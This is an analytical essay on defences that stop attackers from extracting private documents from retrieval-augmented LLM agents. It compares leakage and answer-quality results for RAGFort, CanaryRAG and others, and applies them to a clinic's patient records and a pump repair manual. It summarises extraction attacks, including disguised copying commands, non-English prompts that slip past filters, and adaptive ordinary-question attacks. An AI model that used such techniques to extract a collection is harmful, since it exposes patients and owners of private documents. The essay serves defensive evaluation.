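Xie and colleagues measured leakage and answer quality for four defences on agent A, which answers from medical conversations in the ChatDoctor collection. The recovery rates come from the Pirates attack, which continued after every detection. Their comparison doesn't include differential privacy or synthetic documents.

| Defence | Chunk recovery rate (lower is better) | BERTScore (higher is better) |
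|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.517 |
| Reranking | 95.0% | 0.518 |
| Summarisation | 76.0% | 0.485 |
| RAGFort | 50.2% | 0.493 |
| CanaryRAG | 1.6% | 0.515 |

### Which defences are dominated

One defence Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If $L$ is the recovery rate and $Q$ is the answer quality, defence $d$ dominates defence $e$ when

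$$L_d\le L_e\quad\text{and}\quad Q_d\ge Q_e$$

and at least one of the two differences is not zero. An operator who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a dominated defence.

The five rows make ten pairs, and one side dominates in four of them:

- Reranking dominates having no defence (95.0% against 97.4%, and 0.518 against 0.517).
- RAGFort dominates summarisation (50.2% against 76.0%, and 0.493 against 0.485).
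- CanaryRAG dominates summarisation (1.6% against 76.0%, and 0.515 against 0.485).
- CanaryRAG dominates RAGFort (1.6% against 50.2%, and 0.515 against 0.493).

In each of the other six pairs, one option leaks less and the other gives better answers. Only reranking and CanaryRAG are therefore undominated.

Xie and colleagues describe CanaryRAG as Pareto-optimal. This is correct for this table, but reranking is also Pareto-optimal, even though it lets the attacker copy 95% of the collection. With reranking, the attacker recovers only 12 fewer chunks out of 500 than with no defence, and the margins of error for the two recovery rates overlap. Reranking's BERTScore is only 0.001 higher than with no defence. It beats CanaryRAG only on BERTScore, by 0.003, so CanaryRAG would have dominated reranking too if reranking had scored 0.515 instead of 0.518.

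### Privacy gained and quality lost

The next table compares each defence with no defence. The last column divides the gain in privacy by the loss in quality.

| Defence | Fall in recovery rate | Change in BERTScore | Fall in recovery per 0.01 of BERTScore lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 2.4 points | +0.001 | No loss |
| Summarisation | 21.4 points | −0.032 | 6.7 points |
| RAGFort | 47.2 points | −0.024 | 19.7 points |
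| CanaryRAG | 95.8 points | −0.002 | 479 points |

This ratio is a bad way to choose a defence. Reranking has no loss to divide by, so it would rank first despite protecting almost nothing. A defence that lowered recovery by only five points and BERTScore by 0.0001 would have a ratio of 500 and rank above CanaryRAG, even though 92.4% of the chunks could still be copied. The ratio is also unstable when the loss is small. Because of rounding, CanaryRAG's true loss could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003, which would put its ratio between 319 and 958.

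An operator could instead decide how much extra leakage to accept for better answers. Reranking would be better than CanaryRAG only for an operator who valued 0.01 of BERTScore more than avoiding 311 points of recovery, which seems unlikely. However an operator weighs the two measures, neither summarisation nor RAGFort is the best choice on agent A, because CanaryRAG has lower recovery and a higher BERTScore than either.

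How much answer quality is worth giving up for privacy depends on the documents and on who uses them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on RAG defences in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that there is "no universal exchange rate" between privacy and accuracy. They found that settings that look safe on average can still fail for some kinds of private detail or for questions in other languages.

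### The order changes between agents

Xie and colleagues also measured recovery on the other two agents and with a second attack, RAG-Thief.

| Agent and attack | None | Reranking | Summarisation | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ChatDoctor), Pirates | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| A (ChatDoctor), RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| B (Mini-Wikipedia), Pirates | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
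| B (Mini-Wikipedia), RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| C (Mini-BioASQ), Pirates | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| C (Mini-BioASQ), RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Mean relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

CanaryRAG had the lowest chunk recovery rate in all six tests. Its lead was unclear in one of them, RAG-Thief on agent B, where the attack recovered only eight fewer chunks than it did against summarisation and the margins of error overlapped.

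RAGFort and summarisation each leaked less than the other in three of the six combinations of agent and attack. RAGFort leaked less on agent A under both attacks and on agent B under Pirates. Summarisation leaked less on agent C under both attacks and on agent B under RAG-Thief, where the gap was very large (10.4% against 37.0%). The mean of 0.60 against 0.67 does not show this even split.

To get the bottom row, Xie and colleagues evidently added up the six rates for each defence and divided by the total for no defence. For summarisation this gives

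$$\frac{76.0+65.4+67.0+10.4+43.0+29.4}{97.4+73.4+78.4+49.6+71.0+63.4}=\frac{291.2}{433.2}=0.67$$

This method gives more weight to tests in which the undefended agent leaked a lot. If we instead divide each defended rate by its own undefended rate and average the six results, summarisation and RAGFort nearly tie, at 0.63 and 0.61. If we keep only the stronger attack on each defended agent, as a cautious operator might, RAGFort does better again, scoring 0.59 to summarisation's 0.75. CanaryRAG scores about 0.05 under both methods, so its lead doesn't depend on how we average.

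The Pareto comparison can't be extended to agents B and C, because Xie and colleagues report BERTScore there only for CanaryRAG and the undefended baseline. CanaryRAG lowered the score by 0.003 on agent B and 0.002 on agent C. RAGFort leaks more than summarisation on agent C, so it no longer dominates summarisation there. Summarisation could even dominate RAGFort on that agent, but nobody has published the quality scores needed to check.

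The ranking of other defences also depends on the attack. *RAG-CT* (2026) includes a test of erase-and-check, a defence that shortens a query step by step and runs a safety filter on each version. Erase-and-check worked well against two simpler attacks but poorly against RAG-Thief and Pirates.

### Computing costs

On average, reranking used 1.06 times as much computation as having no defence, summarisation 4.80 times, RAGFort 3.25 times and CanaryRAG 1.90 times. If we count computation as a third measure, CanaryRAG still dominates summarisation and RAGFort on agent A, but reranking no longer dominates having no defence, because it uses 6% more computation.

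A larger generator could change this order, because RAGFort's extra computation grows with the generator, while the summarising model can stay the same size. If the generator needed ten times as much computation, summarisation would need about 1.4 times as much in total as no defence, while RAGFort would still need about 3.25 times as much.

Retrieving four times as many chunks would raise the cost of summarisation from 4.80 times to about 16 times that of the undefended agent as tested.

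The defences also differ in how much they delay the answer. CanaryRAG adds almost no delay, but differential privacy can add more than most patients would accept when asking whether they can take ibuprofen. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* reports that DPSparseVoteRAG, in which many copies of the model vote on each token, took an average of 259 seconds per answer, compared with 8 seconds for the unprotected system.

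### How strong the evidence is

CanaryRAG's lead in recovery against these two attacks is too large for chance to explain, apart from the one close result on agent B. The differences in answer quality are much less certain, because Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for BERTScore. To estimate an average difference to within a margin $m$, a researcher needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

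questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between an agent's defended and undefended scores on the same question. If $\sigma$ were 0.05, an invented but reasonable value, a margin of 0.002 would take about 2,400 questions, while a margin of 0.024 would take only 17. The losses from RAGFort and summarisation are therefore probably real, but the order of CanaryRAG, reranking and no defence on answer quality could easily be due to chance.

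The table also shows each defence at only one setting. A summariser that kept more detail would probably leak more but give better answers. CanaryRAG beats summarisation and RAGFort at the settings shown, but operators could configure either of those defences differently.

The test agents were small, with 500 chunks and generators of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* reports that an attacker extracted a smaller share of an unprotected collection as the collection grew, so the percentages here won't apply to a large company's documents. Larger generators could change the results in either direction, since they tend to follow copying commands more faithfully but may write better summaries.

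Neither attack was implicit, so the table doesn't cover attackers who ask ordinary questions. CanaryRAG could lose its whole advantage against them. Liu and colleagues added a filter that looks for short sequences of text copied from the documents, which reduced copied passages of 20 tokens to 0.0%. An attacker who adapted over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The filter is a different defence from CanaryRAG, but the result shows that measuring only copying can miss a large loss of facts.

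### Who ran the tests

Xie and colleagues developed CanaryRAG and also ran the defences they compared it with, so they had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to find the best settings for the others.

A rebuilt defence can also be incomplete. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, checked the code of defences they had written for their own benchmark. In three defences based on differential privacy, the part meant to change the answer was an unfinished placeholder that returned the text unaltered. These defences still changed which documents the system retrieved, so they lowered the score of an attack that tests whether a record is present, but they had little effect on the leakage of names and email addresses in answers. A researcher who hadn't read the code could have concluded that differential privacy does little to prevent this leakage, when the cause was the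 unfinished code.

We see no sign of such a failure in the CanaryRAG comparison, and we can check the RAGFort results against those of its developers, Li and colleagues.

| | Li and colleagues (RAGFort) | Xie and colleagues (CanaryRAG) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery with reranking | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Mean recovery with summarisation | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Mean recovery with RAGFort | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Generators | 8 to 27 billion parameters | 3 to 8 billion parameters |
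| Collections | Medical dialogues, emails, mathematics problems | Medical conversations, encyclopaedia text, biomedical text |
| Chunks per collection | 320 to 2,500 | 500 |
| Attacks | RAG-Thief and DGEA | RAG-Thief and Pirates |
| Starting prompts for RAG-Thief | 50 to 300 | 10 |
| Model for the meaning test | Sentence-BERT or BERTScore | The agent's own embedding model |

RAGFort looks somewhat weaker in tests by Xie and colleagues, who developed a rival defence, than in those by its own developers, Li and colleagues. However, the most similar tests in the two papers suggest that Xie and colleagues rebuilt it properly. When RAG-Thief attacked medical dialogues, RAGFort reduced recovery to between 49% and 52% of its undefended level in its developers' tests, depending on the generator, and to 51% in Xie and colleagues' test on agent A. RAGFort did worse than this mainly on encyclopaedia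 text under RAG-Thief (75%) and biomedical text under Pirates (76%), which its developers hadn't tried. The method of averaging explains little of the difference between the papers. Li and colleagues' figures fit an average of separate ratios, and calculating Xie and colleagues' result that way gives 0.61 instead of 0.60.

The results for summarisation differ more, and the documents seem to matter here too. On agent A, summarisation was slightly weaker against RAG-Thief than in the same kind of test by Li and colleagues. Its much better average in the newer paper comes from the encyclopaedia and biomedical text. Both papers therefore give fair evidence about the collections they used, but neither establishes a general ranking of summarisation and RAGFort.

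### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would run each defence at several strengths. For a similarity threshold, the researcher would vary the minimum score, and for summarisation the length of the summary. RAGFort has two weights in its switching rule. CanaryRAG has the number of canary strings and the number of alarms before a block. At each strength $s$, the researcher would record the answer quality and the worst leakage over a set of attacks:

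$$L_d(s)=\max_{a\in T_d}\mathrm{leakage}(a,d,s)$$

The set $T_d$ should contain the strongest general attacks, an implicit attack and attacks designed specifically to get around defence $d$. Plotting leakage against quality gives a curve for each defence, and the undominated points across all the curves form the Pareto frontier. An operator can then set a limit on leakage and choose the point with the highest answer quality within that limit.

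*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, published in October 2026, comes close to this design. Its defence multiplies the document and query embeddings by the same random matrix, which shortens them and sometimes makes the retriever choose a near neighbour of the best match. The researchers compared this defence with DPSparseVoteRAG at four privacy budgets, after tuning the number of voters. The table gives their results for an attack on a collection of web text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where lower perplexity means better text.

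| Method | Leaked items | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 358 | 2.83 |
| Random projection | 23 | 2.96 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, budget 1 | 0 | 5.73 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, budget 5 | 33 | 5.46 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, budget 10 | 79 | 4.65 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, budget 20 | 203 | 4.12 |

Random projection dominates DPSparseVoteRAG at budgets of 5, 10 and 20, so a comparison at any one of those settings would have shown no reason to use DPSparseVoteRAG. At a budget of 1, however, DPSparseVoteRAG leaked nothing, which puts it on the frontier. It would suit an operator who can't accept any leaks but can tolerate worse text.

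Another group needs to confirm that random projection works. In the version for ordinary RAG, the original text of the retrieved document still goes into the prompt, so it isn't clear why a command to copy that text would fail. The attacker knew that the system used random projection, but used existing attacks rather than new ones designed to defeat it.

The same study also shows why a test should include a model with no documents. Two attacks that learn from earlier answers had recovery rates of 60% and 75% against the unprotected system, and between 0% and 3% against the defended ones. But their recovery rates against the model with no documents were 30% and 37%. Either that model had memorised much of the public text in the collection, or the scoring counted text that hadn't leaked. It is also odd that the defended systems had lower rates than a model with nothing to leak.

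Comparing defences also requires the attack's result on the undefended system, because any defence looks good against a weak attack. Liu and colleagues describe a test on clinical notes in which the attack barely worked even without the defence, so a low score with the defence was almost no evidence of how well it worked.

*Differentially Private GraphRAG* (November 2026) covers systems that retrieve from a network of linked facts. It compares the RelGuard defence with four others on three systems, two datasets and two attacks. RelGuard best limited the recovery of relations between entities in all 12 combinations. In one of them, the attacker scored 40.94 out of 100 against RelGuard and at least 80.06 against every other defence. RelGuard's answers were generally somewhat worse than those of the other defences. The researchers then varied the privacy budget to study the trade-off between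 privacy and answer quality.

The query classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested is the clearest example of why adapted attacks are useful. It stopped nearly all extraction until they disguised the copying command. Adding a second filter, which blocks answers that overlap too much with the documents, lowered the best result for a disguised attack from 59.6% to 30.0% of the maximum number of chunks the queries could have retrieved.

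Adapted attacks should also include languages other than English. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked extraction prompts in English but allowed 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

None of these studies both varies the strength of the defences and adapts its attacks to every defence. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, calls for researchers to report leakage, retrieval quality, faithfulness, robustness to attack and computing costs together. For the defences in this comparison, we would add the number of private facts exposed, the performance of a substitute built from the stolen answers, and the share of ordinary users the defence blocks. With so many measures, few defences will do better than another on all of them, so the operator has to decide which measures matter most.

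### Choosing for patient records

For the clinic's 3,000 exchanges, the number of patients exposed matters more than the share of chunks recovered. If the rates on agent A also held for the clinic, RAGFort would leave about 1,500 exchanges open to copying, and CanaryRAG would leave up to 72. Even 72 would be a serious breach if the exchanges named patients. CanaryRAG would also do little to stop someone who asked an ordinary question about one person.

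The clinic should therefore first decide what data each user's queries can reach. For a question about Anna's treatment, the system should search only Anna's records, and only after she has proved her identity. General questions, such as the one about ibuprofen, don't need anyone's name, so the clinic could answer them from a synthetic collection generated with differential privacy, as in DP-SynRAG. Any number of users can query such a collection without weakening the privacy guarantee.

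This choice would somewhat reduce answer quality, especially for rare diseases, which few exchanges mention. The clinic could fill these gaps with published medical guidance, which needs no protection. Removing names and other details from the original exchanges instead would keep more of their content, but it offers no guarantee of privacy. It can also harm retrieval, and Liu and colleagues cite a case in which retrieval lost up to 35% of the relevant documents. CanaryRAG could still be useful as an extra layer, because repeated alarms would warn the clinic that someone was trying to copy its collection.

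Before launch, the clinic should test whether an attacker can learn anything about a named patient, and have clinicians check the answers for wrong doses and missing warnings. The clinic could infer very little about either problem from a BERTScore of 0.515.

### Choosing for a product manual

A company that makes industrial pumps might have a private repair manual of 2,000 chunks. Its technicians need exact part numbers and bolt settings. The company loses little if a rival learns one procedure, but a lot if the rival copies the whole manual.

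The recovery rate measures the loss that matters here, and CanaryRAG is the best starting point among the four defences. If the company wanted recovery below 10%, only CanaryRAG would meet that limit in all six tests, with a highest rate of 8.8%. Summarisation might drop a bolt setting, and differential privacy would hide any procedure that appears in only one chunk.

Technicians who ask the agent for the exact wording of a safety procedure could set off CanaryRAG's alarm. The company could instead let them log in and open that page of the manual directly.

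A rival could still collect the facts through ordinary questions, so the company also needs to limit how many different chunks each account can retrieve. If a technician normally needs 40 chunks a month, a monthly limit of 200 would rarely affect their work. A rival with one account would need at least ten months to reach all 2,000 chunks. With ten accounts, the rival could do it in one month, so the company should ask for a pump's serial number before opening an account.
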